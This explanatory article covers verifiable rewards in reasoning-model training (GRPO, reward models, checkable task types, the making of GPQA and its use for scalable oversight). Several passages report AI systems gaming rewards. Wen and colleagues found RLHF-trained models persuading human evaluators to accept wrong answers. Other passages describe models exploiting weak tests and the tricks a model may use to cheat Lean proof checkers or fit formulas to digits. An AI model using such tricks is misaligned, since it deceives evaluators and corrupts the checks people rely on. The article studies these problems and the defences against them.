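# Tasks with checkable answers for training and testing reasoning models: GPQA, SciBench, NuminaMath and the limits of verifiable rewards

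## What is a verifiable reward?

A verifiable reward is a training score that a program computes by checking an AI model's answer against a stored answer, a test or a rule. Large language models first learn to predict text. Developers then train them further by having them attempt tasks and adjusting them according to the results. For reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, many of these tasks come from mathematics, programming and science, where a program can quickly check an answer. Similar tasks are also used to evaluate models, including those in GPQA (multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry) and SciBench (university-level calculations). Developers use NuminaMath, a large collection of mathematics problems with solutions, mostly for training.

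In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a model samples answers, and training makes it more likely to give answers that pass a check. Each task has a question ("What is 17 × 24?"), a reference answer (408), and a checker, often called a verifier in papers. Here, the checker would be a few lines of code that compare the last number in the model's response with 408. The reward is 1 if the checker accepts the answer and 0 if it does not.

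The reference answer need not be a number. Programming tasks instead use a set of tests that the code must pass, and an instruction such as "answer in two paragraphs" can be checked by a rule, with no stored answer. *ReSyn* (2026), a paper on generating such tasks automatically, defines a task as a question paired with a checker. The size of the reward is also a convention. The training recipe in *Tulu 3* (2024) gave a reward of 10 for a correct answer, and some developers add a bonus for putting the answer in the right format. In the basic version, the checker evaluates only the result, not the working.

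### One training step

Training repeats a short cycle thousands of times:

1. The training program picks a question and has the model answer it several times. The model picks its words partly at random, so the answers differ.
2. The checker marks each answer 1 or 0.
3. The program compares the marks within the group and gives every answer an "advantage", a number that is positive if the answer beat the group's average and negative if it fell short.
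4. The program changes the model's parameters slightly, so that answers with a positive advantage become more probable and answers with a negative one less probable.

The most widely used rule for the third step is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). It takes each reward, subtracts the group's mean and divides by the group's standard deviation:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

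Suppose the model answers a question eight times and gets it right twice, with a reward of 1 for each right answer and 0 for each wrong one. The mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25, and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433. Each right answer then has an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433, or about +1.73, and each wrong answer has (0 − 0.25)/0.433, or about −0.58. The eight advantages sum to zero, so when right answers are rare in a group, each one is reinforced more strongly than each wrong answer is discouraged.

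| Right answers out of 8 | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantage if right | Advantage if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | none | no signal |
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.331 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.433 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.875 | 0.331 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | no signal | none |

Every word of an answer receives the same advantage. If a right answer contains a pointless or mistaken step, training makes that step more probable along with the rest. The table leaves out two parts of GRPO that limit how much the model changes. GRPO caps how far one update can shift the probability of an answer, and it penalizes the model for drifting too far from a reference copy.

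If all eight answers are wrong or all eight are right, as in the first and last rows of the table, every reward equals the mean and the question contributes no update. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, proved that with pass/fail rewards the standard deviation in the table is exactly the strength of the update (leaving the two brakes aside). It multiplies a direction that points away from the wrong answers and towards the right ones, so the update is strongest when the answers are evenly split.

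A group of answers gives no signal when all are right or all are wrong, and how often that happens depends on the question's difficulty. If the model solves a question with probability p, the chance for a group of G answers is p^G + (1 − p)^G. With groups of eight, that is under 1% for a question the model gets right half the time, and about 66% for one it gets right one time in twenty. Bay and Yearick applied the formula to Big-Math, a set of 215,608 problems, each with a record of how often a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, solved it in 64 attempts. At a group size of eight, 44% of problems would give no signal, and at 64 the share is still 17%. They count 11.2% as giving no signal at any group size, because the model solved them either never or every time. That figure is probably somewhat too high, since a model that fails a problem 64 times in a row might still solve it once in 200 attempts.

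One remedy is to discard groups of answers that are all right or all wrong. The training system in *DAPO* (2025) keeps sampling until it has filled the batch with questions that the model answered sometimes rightly and sometimes wrongly. *DAPO* reports that training reached the same performance sooner, despite the extra sampling. It also reports that the number of questions the model answered correctly every time kept growing during training. A problem set is thus useful only for training models of roughly the right strength, and it becomes less useful as they improve, which is a large part of why developers want so many hard problems.

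In theory, the cycle reliably makes right answers more likely. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) proves that GRPO with pass/fail rewards raises the probability of success above that of the reference model. Researchers disagree about whether the model gains new abilities or only produces more dependably what it could already do.

### The alternative: a reward learned from preferences

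Before RLVR, the usual source of reward was a reward model, a second neural network that developers train on human judgments to score answers. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), from OpenAI, is the best-known account. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt from best to worst. The training data covered about 33,000 prompts. The reward model learned from these rankings to give each response a single number, and the gap between two numbers predicts which response a person would prefer. A gap of zero means even odds, and a gap of 1 means a person is expected to pick the higher-scoring response about 73% of the time. OpenAI then used reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce responses with high scores.

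This approach works for anything people can compare, including poems and advice, but the score is only a guess at what people prefer. The contractors agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, and the reward models predicted the choices of the contractors they had learned from 72.4% of the time (69.6% for other contractors). That is about as well as one could hope, given how often the contractors disagreed, but it still means the models got more than a quarter of the comparisons wrong. Reinforcement learning favours whatever scores well, including answers that the reward model overrates.

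*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) is the standard study of what happens when a model is optimised against a reward model. It used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human judges, so that true quality could be measured exactly, and trained against an imperfect imitation of it. According to *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), true quality first rose as the trained model moved away from its starting point, and then fell. This is a case of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure loses its value once people optimise for it.

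Real people can be fooled in the same way. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained a model to answer questions about long passages and argue for its answers, using a reward model built from public votes on chatbot responses. The training mostly improved the model's arguing, since human evaluators, who had three minutes per question, approved its answers 9.4 percentage points more often than before, while the share of correct answers barely rose. On questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, evaluators accepted the wrong answer 46.7% of the time before training and 70.2% after.

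Developers may also have to retrain the reward model during training, because the language model's answers change and stop resembling the ones the reward model learned from. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) gives both reasons, exploitation of the reward and the resources needed for retraining, for not using a neural reward model on reasoning tasks. A checker is a fixed rule that takes almost no compute to run and needs no retraining. It rejects 409 when the correct answer is 408, however persuasive the explanation.

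Verifiable rewards can have the same problem. In a second experiment, on programming, Wen and colleagues used no reward model. They rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests for each problem, out of an average of 34, and again human approval rose (by 14.3 points) while correctness barely changed. That reward was verifiable by the definition above, but the two tests were a poor check. The Tulu 3 team saw a milder version of the problem with sounder checks. As training moved the model further from its starting point, its average score on a broad set of tests typically fell, even as it improved on the kind of task that earned the reward.

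The other limit is that verifiable rewards only cover tasks with checkable answers, and most of the requests that customers sent to OpenAI's models in the 2022 work had no reference answer. OpenAI labeled about 57% of them as open-ended writing or brainstorming, and about 18% as classification or question answering.

### How the pieces came together

GRPO and verifiable rewards are separate ideas that were introduced separately. DeepSeek introduced GRPO in *DeepSeekMath* (2024) as a less resource-intensive form of an older algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO). PPO needs an additional network, the value model, to estimate an answer's expected score. GRPO instead uses the average score of a group of answers to the same question. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) estimates that this roughly halves the memory and computation required for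 training. *DeepSeekMath* sampled 64 answers per question and scored them with a trained reward model rather than a verifiable reward.

Tulu 3 introduced the name RLVR later in 2024. It did the reverse, keeping PPO and replacing the reward model with a checker, and trained on roughly 30,000 prompts from two mathematics sets and one set of instructions with checkable constraints. It presented this as a simplification of existing methods, and rewarding correct answers was not new. Adding a reward model's scores to the checker's made the results noisier and, on mathematics, worse. The gains from RLVR were modest. The smaller Tulu 3 model went from 84.3% to 87.6% on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and from 42.0% to 43.7% on MATH, a harder set. DeepSeek-R1 combined the two ideas in January 2025, and most later work has followed it.

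### Training sets, tests and scores

The same kind of task can be used to train a model or to test it, but no individual task should be used for both. A training set contains the questions whose rewards update the model. Developers keep the questions in a test, or benchmark, out of training so that the score reflects how well the model handles problems it has not seen. GSM8K is divided into a training set and a test set, and Tulu 3 trained on the first and reported scores on the second. Tulu 3 also set aside whole benchmarks, including GPQA, and ran them only on finished models, because a team that repeatedly checks its progress against a test will end up fitting its choices to that test.

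Accuracy is the share of questions that a model answers correctly. Because answers vary between attempts, developers often sample several per question and average the scores. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) set out the usual way to estimate it, which is to sample n answers, count the correct ones, calculate the probability that k answers drawn from those n would all be wrong, and subtract that probability from 1.

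$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

For the eight earlier answers, two of which were right, pass@1 is 25% and pass@4 is 1 − 15/70, or 79%. (The simpler formula 1 − (1 − p)^k, with p = 0.25, gives 68%. It underestimates pass@k on average.) Pass@k assumes that something can pick out the right answer afterwards. Tests may do that for code, but someone with four conflicting answers to a physics question has no such check.

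Majority voting needs no checker. The model answers the same question many times, and its most frequent final answer is used. The method comes from *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022), where sampling 40 answers per question improved arithmetic on all four models tested. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) explains that voting works because different correct lines of reasoning lead to the same answer, while mistakes tend to lead to different ones. In the example of eight answers, the two right ones win the vote if the six wrong ones all differ, but lose if three of the six agree.

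Contamination, the presence of a test's questions or answers in a model's training data, can spoil the test by letting the model score by recall. Developers search the training data for strings of words that also appear in the test (ten in a row, in DeepSeek's case) and delete the matches, but DeepSeek acknowledged that this misses paraphrases.

A test is saturated when the best models score so close to the ceiling that it no longer separates them. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) compared the spread in scores among the top five models on each of 60 benchmarks with the spread that chance alone would produce, and found 29 of the benchmarks highly saturated. Older benchmarks and those with fewer questions tended to be more saturated. Keeping the test questions private made no measurable difference, but only four of the 60 benchmarks did so, too few to show whether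 it helps.

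## Which kinds of task can be checked automatically?

A program can check an answer once someone has defined "correct" as something a computer can determine, such as a match with a stored answer, a passed test or a measured length. The table compares ten common kinds of task, which differ most in how often a guess passes and how much work each task takes to write.

| Kind of task | What the task stores | What the checker does | How often a guess passes | Cost to write | Main use |
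|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | The right letter | Compares letters | 25% with four options | Low, though good wrong options take work | Testing |
| Single number | A number and a tolerance | Compares values | Rarely, unless the answer is a small whole number | Low | Both |
| Symbolic expression | A reference expression | Tests whether two expressions are equal | Very rarely | Low | Both |
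| Code | A set of tests | Runs the code | Very rarely, if the tests are thorough | Moderate to high | Both |
| Countable instructions | A rule and its settings | Counts or matches text | Almost never to almost always, depending on the rule | Very low | Both |
| Generated puzzles | A generator and a checker | Applies the puzzle's rules | Usually rarely | One program, then almost nothing per puzzle | Both |
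| Formal proof | A statement in a formal language | Checks every step | Practically never | An expert's time for each statement | Both |
| Agent task | A starting state and a checking function | Inspects the computer afterwards | Rarely, if the function is strict | High | Both |
| Forecast | A question, a date and a source for the outcome | Compares the forecast with the event | 50% on an even yes/no question | Low, but with a long wait | Testing |
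| Optimisation | A scoring program, often with a record to beat | Measures the solution | Any valid attempt earns some score | Moderate | Both |

### Answers compared with a key

A multiple-choice task might ask which planet has the shortest year and offer Venus, Mercury, Mars and Earth as options A to D. The task stores the correct letter, B, and the checker looks for it in the response. GPQA uses this format. A blind guess is right a quarter of the time, which is tolerable in a test because readers can allow for it when they interpret the score. For example, a model that knows half the answers and guesses the rest will score about 62.5%. Guessing does more damage in training. If a model guesses eight times at a question it cannot solve, there is a 90% chance that at least one guess is right, and GRPO then reinforces the reasoning that came before that guess. Reflection, a company that publishes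 its models' weights, removed multiple-choice, yes/no and other guessable questions from its reinforcement learning data, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

Asking for a number makes guessing harder. "A stone falls 20 metres. How many seconds does it take, ignoring air resistance?" has the answer 2.02, and a checker with a tolerance of 1% would accept 2.03 and reject 2.2. SciBench consists of calculations like this. A question such as "How many real solutions does this equation have?" also has a numerical answer, but the answer is nearly always 0, 1, 2 or 3, so it is about as easy to guess as the answer to a multiple-choice question. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) classifies a task as vulnerable if uninformed guesses pass more than 10% of the time.

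Symbolic expressions are even harder to guess, but they are also harder to compare. Asked to differentiate x² sin x, one model may write 2x sin x + x² cos x and another x(2 sin x + x cos x). Both are right, so the checker has to do some algebra, or evaluate the expressions at several values of x, to compare each one with the stored answer.

### Answers that a program runs, counts or measures

A coding task stores tests instead of an answer. Suppose the task is to write a function that returns the second-largest distinct value in a list, and the tests check that [3, 1, 2] gives 2 and [5, 5, 4] gives 4. A function that sorts the list and takes the second value from the end passes the first test but fails the second, because it returns 5. Without the second test, training would reward the mistake, and real test suites often have gaps like this.

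Larger coding tasks give the model a whole software project with a known fault, and the checker runs the project's tests after the model edits the code. Barber and Denain, writing in January 2026 for the research group Epoch AI, interviewed 18 people who build or buy training tasks. Several of them put the usual price at $200 to $2,000 per task, with rare software tasks reaching $20,000.

Instructions with countable constraints are much easier to check. For "Describe the Moon in exactly three bullet points, without using any commas", a program can count the bullets and search for commas. Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023) introduced the best-known test of this sort, IFEval, in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*. It has 541 prompts covering 25 types of instruction. They attached one to three randomly chosen instructions to each base prompt, used a language model to find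 contradictory combinations and rephrase the rest, and then edited every prompt by hand.

Even simple automatic checks can misjudge a response. If the instruction is to end an email with a particular sentence and the model puts that sentence in bold, a plain text match fails because of the added asterisks. IFEval therefore has a strict check and a loose one. The loose check tries eight versions of the response, with and without the bold markers, the first line and the last line, and accepts the response if any version passes. It would accept the email, but it can also accept a response that is too long, since deleting a line may bring it under the limit. GPT-4 followed every instruction in 76.9% of prompts on the strict check and 79.3% on the loose one.

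A larger weakness is that the checker doesn't test the rest of the response. One IFEval prompt is a question about who built the first artificial ice rink, with a limit of 487 words. Almost any short reply passes, even if it names the wrong person. The method has still spread. IFBench, a harder successor, has 58 types of constraint, according to *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following* (2026). Developers also train models on such instructions, as they did with Tulu 3. *MM-IFEval-Pro* (2026) notes that most of these tests are still centred on English.

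In an optimisation task, such as planning the shortest round trip through 30 towns, the checker returns a measurement instead of a pass or fail. It confirms that the route visits every town once and adds up the distances, so nobody needs to know the best route in advance. In training, eight attempts will usually produce eight different lengths, which avoids the problem of groups that give no signal. However, GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which magnifies trivial differences when the eight routes are almost equally long.

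### Puzzles generated with their solutions

A program can also write the questions. For example, a puzzle might ask for 47 using the numbers 2, 5 and 9 once each. The program picks the three numbers and calculates 5 × 9 + 2, which guarantees that a solution exists, then leaves that expression out of the question. The checker evaluates the model's expression, so it also accepts 2 + 9 × 5.

*RLVE* (2025) describes the general design as a template for the question, a generator that fills it in, a checker and a difficulty setting. In its example of sorting a list of numbers, raising the difficulty makes the list longer. *REASONING GYM* (Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues, 2025) presents the best-known library of this kind, with more than 100 generators covering algebra, logic, graphs, games and other subjects. *TRON* (2026) extends the idea to pictures, with 520 generators of visual puzzles.

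Unlike a fixed problem set, a generator can create new puzzles once training begins, so a model cannot have memorised their answers beforehand. The generator can also make the puzzles harder as the model improves. Stojanovski and colleagues tested gradually increasing the difficulty by training a small model to spell words backwards. One copy started with three-letter words and moved to longer ones whenever it succeeded more than 70% of the time over 20 training steps. Another copy saw words of all lengths from the start. The first learned faster and ended up more accurate, even on the longest words.

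It is less clear whether practice on artificial puzzles helps with anything else. Stojanovski and colleagues trained two small models on generated algebra, arithmetic and geometry problems. On MATH, the set of harder problems that Tulu 3 also used, Qwen2.5-3B rose from 48.5% to 58.2%, but Llama-3.2-3B rose only from 45.1% to 46.2%. On GSM8K, each gained half a point, less than the margin of error. In a separate experiment, training Qwen on algorithmic puzzles raised its score on algebra puzzles from 23.8% to 52.9%. These results show that some skill carries over, but how much depends heavily on the model. Both models are also far smaller than those companies now deploy.

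### Formal proofs

Most mathematics consists of proofs, and a proof in ordinary prose needs a human reader or a model to judge it. Lean, a programming language for mathematics, removes that need. Consider the claim that the sum of two even numbers is even. Someone writes the claim as a formal statement, and the task stores it. The model then writes a proof, and Lean checks it in three steps:

1. The model's proof is usually a list of short commands, called tactics, such as "simplify" or "split into cases". Lean expands them into a complete proof made of elementary steps. Here, if the numbers are 2m and 2n, the proof has to supply m + n and show that 2m + 2n = 2(m + n).
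2. A small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from the definitions, from theorems already proved or from the rules of logic. In Lean the kernel does nothing else, so a faulty tactic can at worst produce a proof that the kernel rejects.
3. Lean lists the axioms that the proof relies on. This matters because Lean lets users leave a gap with the placeholder "sorry" and records the gap as an extra axiom. A checker that permits only Lean's three standard axioms will reject an unfinished proof.

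A model trained to earn a reward may try to get around these steps. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the same category as malicious ones, and for high-risk cases it recommends a stricter tool called Comparator. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, lists the tricks Comparator blocks, such as proving a slightly different statement or redefining a term so that the conjecture becomes trivially true. Comparator compiles the submission in an isolated environment, requires the statement and every definition behind it to match a trusted copy, and rechecks the whole proof with the kernel.

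After that, a wrong answer can pass only if there is a bug in the kernel, in Comparator or in the isolated environment, or if the stored statement is wrong. A wrong statement is the most likely cause. For example, Lean's subtraction on natural numbers stops at zero, so 3 − 5 equals 0, and a formula copied from a textbook can mean something different in Lean. People who formalise problems in bulk, as in the NuminaMath-LEAN collection, have to avoid such errors in thousands of statements.

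### Agent tasks and the UI-Mate test

An agent is a model that acts on a computer by clicking, typing or running commands. For example, it might be asked to put the total of column B in cell B13 of budget.xlsx and save the file. The task includes a snapshot of the computer at the start and a function that opens the saved file and reads cell B13. *OS-MAP* (2025) explains why the final state is checked: any sequence of actions that reaches the target state counts as success, so the agent may use the mouse, a formula or a script.

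Writing the checking function is often the hard part. *OSWorld* (2024), a benchmark of everyday computer tasks, has functions tailored to each task and its software. *OS-Omni* (2026) describes how the evidence to be checked may be in a saved file, an application's database, a user profile or a phone's storage. OS-MAP's developers had to reverse-engineer programs to find it. The environment also has to be built. Barber and Denain cite about $20,000 for a replica of a website, and one of their interviewees mentioned $300,000 for a good copy of a complex product such as Slack, though hundreds of tasks can share one replica.

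Some scoring functions give partial credit, which makes scores easy to misread. *Work2Skill* (2026) notes that the "success rate" in OSWorld's reporting script is an average that includes partial scores, so the share of tasks the agent fully completed can be lower.

With so much custom code, the checkers themselves need checking. Tencent's *UI-Mate* (2026), published in August, describes a system that generates agent tasks for reinforcement learning and puts each checker through a simple test. Let E₀ be the state of the computer at the start, E* a finished state that the task generator knows how to reach, and R the checker. The test requires

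$$R(E_0) = 0, \qquad R(E^*) = 1$$

The first condition rules out tasks that an agent could pass by doing nothing. The second shows that at least one state passes, so the task is not impossible. The test also catches many ordinary bugs, such as a checker that looks for the file in the wrong folder.

However, the two conditions cover only two states, and an agent can leave the computer in a vast number of others. Suppose the spreadsheet checker only tests whether B13 contains a number. It gives 0 on the original file and 1 on the finished one, but it also gives 1 to an agent that types 7. A checker that requires one particular formula also meets both conditions, but it rejects an agent that reached the right total another way. *UI-Mate* acknowledges that the finished state and the checker can agree perfectly because both reflect the same misunderstanding of the task.

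It therefore adds two tests. One alters a finished state so that it looks plausible but is wrong, and the checker has to reject it. The other builds a different but legitimate solution, which the checker has to accept. The developers then watch real attempts for mismatches between the instruction and the reward, and repair the task where they find them. This is much better evidence, but it still covers only a few states, and a model in training will try many more. A function that only reads B13 also won't detect damage elsewhere, such as the agent deleting another file along the way.

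### Tasks that nobody can answer yet

In most of these examples, whoever wrote the task knew an answer. Some tasks have no known answer when they are written, and a forecast is the simplest case. "Will it rain at Heathrow on 1 May next year?" comes with a date and a named weather record, and the answer arrives by itself. If the model gives a probability p, a common score is (p − o)², where o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, and lower is better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if it rains and 0.64 if it stays dry. If the true chance is q, the expected score is

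$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2$$

which is lowest when p = q, so a model does best by reporting the probability it actually assigns. The wait is a serious obstacle to training. Developers can use past events instead, but only ones that happened after the model's training data ends, and they must keep the outcome out of any search results the model sees.

Some open problems in mathematics may never be solved, but a program could immediately recognise a correct answer. A Hadamard matrix, for example, is a square grid of +1s and −1s in which any two rows match in exactly half their positions. To check one with 668 rows, a program compares 222,778 pairs of rows, which takes a moment. Finding one is much harder because there are 2 to the power of 446,224 ways to fill the grid. Mathematicians had no example of that size until August 2026, when an Anthropic researcher reported one and credited three people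 and the AI model Claude. Epoch AI had included the problem in FrontierMath: Open Problems, a set of unsolved problems that come with checkers.

Wang, Motwani and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Progress Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification*, compiled a similar set called HorizonMath, with 113 mostly unsolved problems. The checks give different degrees of certainty:

- Where the task is to find an object with certain properties, such as a Hadamard matrix, the program checks all of them and the result is certain.
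- Where the task is to beat a record, for example for packing shapes tightly, the program measures the new solution and compares it with the old one.
- Where the task is to find an exact formula for a quantity known only as a decimal, the program compares up to 20 digits. A match is strong evidence but not a proof, and a model could also cheat by fitting a formula to the digits. The question therefore shows at most five significant figures, and a language model screens answers for forbidden shortcuts.

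These checkers cannot pass the UI-Mate test, because there is no finished state to try them on. According to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*, its team instead tests them on variants of the problems with known solutions. Even so, when the set grew to 50 problems in July 2026, Epoch AI removed two because their checkers might have missed a correct solution. A program can also confirm an object that someone has found but cannot confirm that none exists. Epoch AI roughly guesses that 10% to 40% of its problems have no solution that the checker could accept. The format also favours combinatorics and number theory, where questions often ask for a concrete object.

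Lean avoids much of this because a model can prove or disprove a conjecture, and a general theorem is as easy to check as a single object. Adamczewski and Bloom used it for FrontierMath Erdős, a set of 68 conjectures posed or popularised by the mathematician Paul Erdős, all open in August 2026. In the first run, GPT-6 Astra resolved two with a budget of $300 per problem, and four other models resolved none. By 29 October, people and AI systems had solved 17, many of them in OpenAI's release of over 700 proofs, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026).

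When a test requires proofs in Lean, the model has to formalise its argument as well as find it. In an extreme case described in Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), an 18-page proof about distances between points became 1.2 million lines of Lean, mainly because it relied on a deep result that Lean's library did not contain. A low score on such a test may therefore understate a model's mathematical ability.

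### What suits training and what suits testing

In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, Wei lists five properties that make a task easy to train on: people agree on what a good solution is, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the result closely tracks quality, and the score can rank solutions instead of only passing or failing them. Wei predicts that AI will solve every solvable task that is easy to verify, and expects solvable problems with all five properties to be solved within a few years.

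Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted a model in training to succeed on at least 2–3% of attempts, or once in 64 or 128, and one suggested dropping a task once the success rate reaches about 70%. Open problems are almost by definition too hard, since nearly every attempt earns 0. Resistance to cheating matters more in training than in testing, because training reinforces any trick that works. The start-up Mechanize estimates that developers spend about $2,400 on computing for each training task, so a cheap task with a bad checker can waste far more money than it saves.

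Testing can use fewer tasks and slower checks than training does. A test can include problems that no current model solves, and it can tolerate some guessing. But it must be free of contamination and not yet saturated. Generated puzzles and new open problems avoid contamination by design.

The second condition has become harder to meet. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) argues that the usual text questions, which are easy to grade and which experts can answer within hours, no longer challenge the best models. It suggests alternatives such as optimisation tasks, including AlgoTune, which measures how much a model can speed up numerical programs. A model that matched the human record on such a task could still score higher. Its main example of a test that models have outgrown is GPQA.

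## How was GPQA built, and for what purpose?

Researchers at New York University and the AI company Anthropic released GPQA, short for Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A, in November 2023. It contains science questions that a specialist should be able to answer but a clever outsider should not, even with a search engine and plenty of time. Developers mostly use GPQA to compare models, but its makers wanted it for testing scalable oversight, meaning methods for supervising a model on questions the supervisors could not answer themselves. That purpose helps explain why they paid outsiders to spend many hours on questions they were expected to get wrong.

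### How a question got into the set

GPQA's makers ask people not to put its questions online, where they could end up in training data. Here is an invented question in the same form, though probably easier than most of the real ones:

> In a large population where people pair at random, a recessive disease affects 1 person in 10,000. Two first cousins from this population have a child. With no other information about the family, what is the chance that the child has the disease?
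>
> (A) 1 in 750  (B) 1 in 1,400  (C) 1 in 1,600  (D) 1 in 10,000

A recessive disease appears only in someone with two faulty copies of a gene. If 1 person in 10,000 has two, then 1 copy in 100 is faulty, because 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. A child of first cousins has a 1/16 chance of inheriting the same ancestral copy from both parents, and in that case one faulty ancestral copy is enough to cause the disease. Otherwise the child's two copies are independent. The chance is therefore

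$$\tfrac{1}{16}(0.01) + \tfrac{15}{16}(0.0001) \approx 0.00072$$

or about 1 in 1,400, which is option B. Each wrong option is where a particular mistake leads. C leaves out the second term, D ignores the family connection, and A uses 1/8 in place of 1/16. That last mistake is easy to make with a search engine, because 1/8 is the standard figure for how closely first cousins are related.

*Can good benchmarks contain mistakes?* (2024), an essay for NYU by GPQA's first author, David Rein, describes how the team checked its questions. Someone with PhD-level training in the field writes the question and an explanation of the answer. Another expert in the field, the first validator, tries to answer it and comments on it. Suppose the first draft of the cousin question left out the words "where people pair at random". The validator would object that, without that condition, the share of faulty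 copies doesn't follow from the number of sick people, and the writer would add the missing words. A second expert validator answers the revised version.

The team allowed only one revision, so problems the second validator found were not fixed. Rein cites a physics question that was released with a misused technical term, even though the second validator had pointed it out and suggested better wording.

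Three skilled non-experts also tried each question. Bowman's (2023) workshop slides, *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, describe them as people from a different scientific or technical field, with access to Google and tens of minutes to work. The makers offered them large bonuses for right answers, and they spent over 35 minutes per question on average. Their effort matters because a question can seem Google-proof simply because non-experts didn't try hard enough to answer it.

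Rein roughly estimated 30 minutes for writing a question, 15 for each expert validation and 20 for each non-expert attempt, for a total of two hours, or about $200 at the average pay of almost $100 an hour. The whole project cost about $120,000 without Rein's own salary, enough for around 600 questions at that rate. The real figures vary around these averages; non-experts, for example, took 35 minutes. At about $200 a question, GPQA was at the cheap end of the range that Barber and Denain reported for training tasks. Rein thought recruitment was a problem as well as money, because the people with the deepest expertise mostly have good jobs already and have to want to help.

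### What the experts and non-experts scored

The expert validators chose the writer's answer 65% of the time. Non-experts with full web access did so 34% of the time, and random guessing would score 25%. If both groups guessed whenever they didn't know the answer, the experts knew about 53% of the answers and the non-experts about 12%, so half an hour of searching helped the non-experts little.

Even so, 65% looks low for people answering questions in their own field. When a validator disagrees with a writer, either the question is faulty or the validator has slipped. Rein's team read all the expert responses and found that in a quarter of the disagreements the validator admitted or described a mistake of their own. Counting those cases as agreement gives

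$$0.65 + 0.25 \times 0.35 = 0.7375$$

or about 74%. Rein takes the remaining 26% as an upper limit on the share of faulty questions, since two people in the same subfield can know different things and some of the validators were probably just wrong without realising it. The adjustment could also err in the other direction. An expert who has seen the official answer may concede too readily, and two experts may agree on a wrong one.

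### Three sets and several expert baselines

GPQA comes in three nested sets. The extended set has every question the team collected. Filtering left 448 questions in the main set and 198 in GPQA Diamond, the set on which developers usually report scores.

Sources disagree about which questions belong in Diamond. According to Rein, a question qualifies if both expert validators answered it correctly, or if one did and the other made a clear, demonstrable mistake. Steel.dev's *GPQA Diamond* page, a public leaderboard, calls Diamond the hardest subset and lists 448 questions under that name before giving the right number. Rein's definition should carry more weight. It would tend to make the set easier for experts, because it excludes the questions on which they failed, but Diamond could still be the hardest set for everyone else.

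Sources disagree even more about the expert baseline for Diamond. LabIndex, a directory of AI benchmarks, gives 81.3%. The *GPQA* page of Inspect Evals, a UK government library of AI tests, gives 69.7% and credits it to the GPQA paper, while also giving 65% for experts in general. OpenAI's *FrontierScience* gives 70% and credits the same paper. Until models passed all of these figures, the choice of baseline could determine whether a model appeared to beat the experts. A score of 75%, for example, is above the 69.7% and 70% baselines but below the 81.3% one.

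The 81.3% figure is probably the validators' accuracy on the 198 Diamond questions. Two validators answered each question, for a total of 396 answers. If both were right on 124 questions and one was right on the other 74, they gave 322 right answers, or 81.3%. But the team had picked these questions because the validators did well on them. By Rein's definition, at least one of the two had to be right on every question, so the validators would have scored at least 50% on Diamond even if they had guessed every answer.

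A simplified example shows how much this can inflate a score. Suppose every question is sound and any expert has a 70% chance of getting it right. Two experts will both be right on 49% of the questions. They score 100% on those questions because the questions were selected that way, but a new expert would still score 70%. Real selection also removes faulty questions, so new experts ought to do better on Diamond than the 65% that validators scored on the extended set, though they probably wouldn't reach 81.3%.

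That is roughly where 69.7% falls. It also equals 138 correct answers out of 198, which is consistent with a new group of experts answering each Diamond question once. This is weak evidence, since about one in five percentages given to one decimal place would match a whole number of correct answers out of 198. Neither Inspect Evals nor *FrontierScience* identifies the people who took the test. If they were a new group, 69.7% is the fairer of the two baselines, because nobody chose the questions based on those experts' answers.

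### Why the judge must not see the key

Bowman's slides describe the aim as finding a way to use language models to answer factual questions that no human could otherwise answer, while people still decide what to believe. The preferred method was debate, in which two AI models defend different answers and a human judge, who knows less than either model, decides between them. The hope is that defending a lie is harder than exposing one.

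Suppose the judge is a physicist and the question is the one about cousins. One model defends 1 in 750 and cites the figure of 1/8. The other replies that 1/8 measures how closely related the cousins are, and that their child's chance of inheriting the same copy of a gene from both parents is half that. The physicist could not have come up with this point but can check it by drawing a family tree. Without the second model, the physicist would have seen only a confident argument for the wrong answer, supported by a real figure from genetics.

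To test whether debate works like this, an experimenter needs questions with three properties. The judge must be unable to answer them alone, or the debate has nothing to add. The experimenter must know the right answer, to tell whether the judge reached the truth or merely felt convinced. And an expert must be able to reach that answer, so that an honest debater has something true to explain. The GPQA team's three kinds of check closely match these needs. The question writer supplies the correct answer, the expert validators show that an expert can reach it, and the non-experts stand in for the judge.

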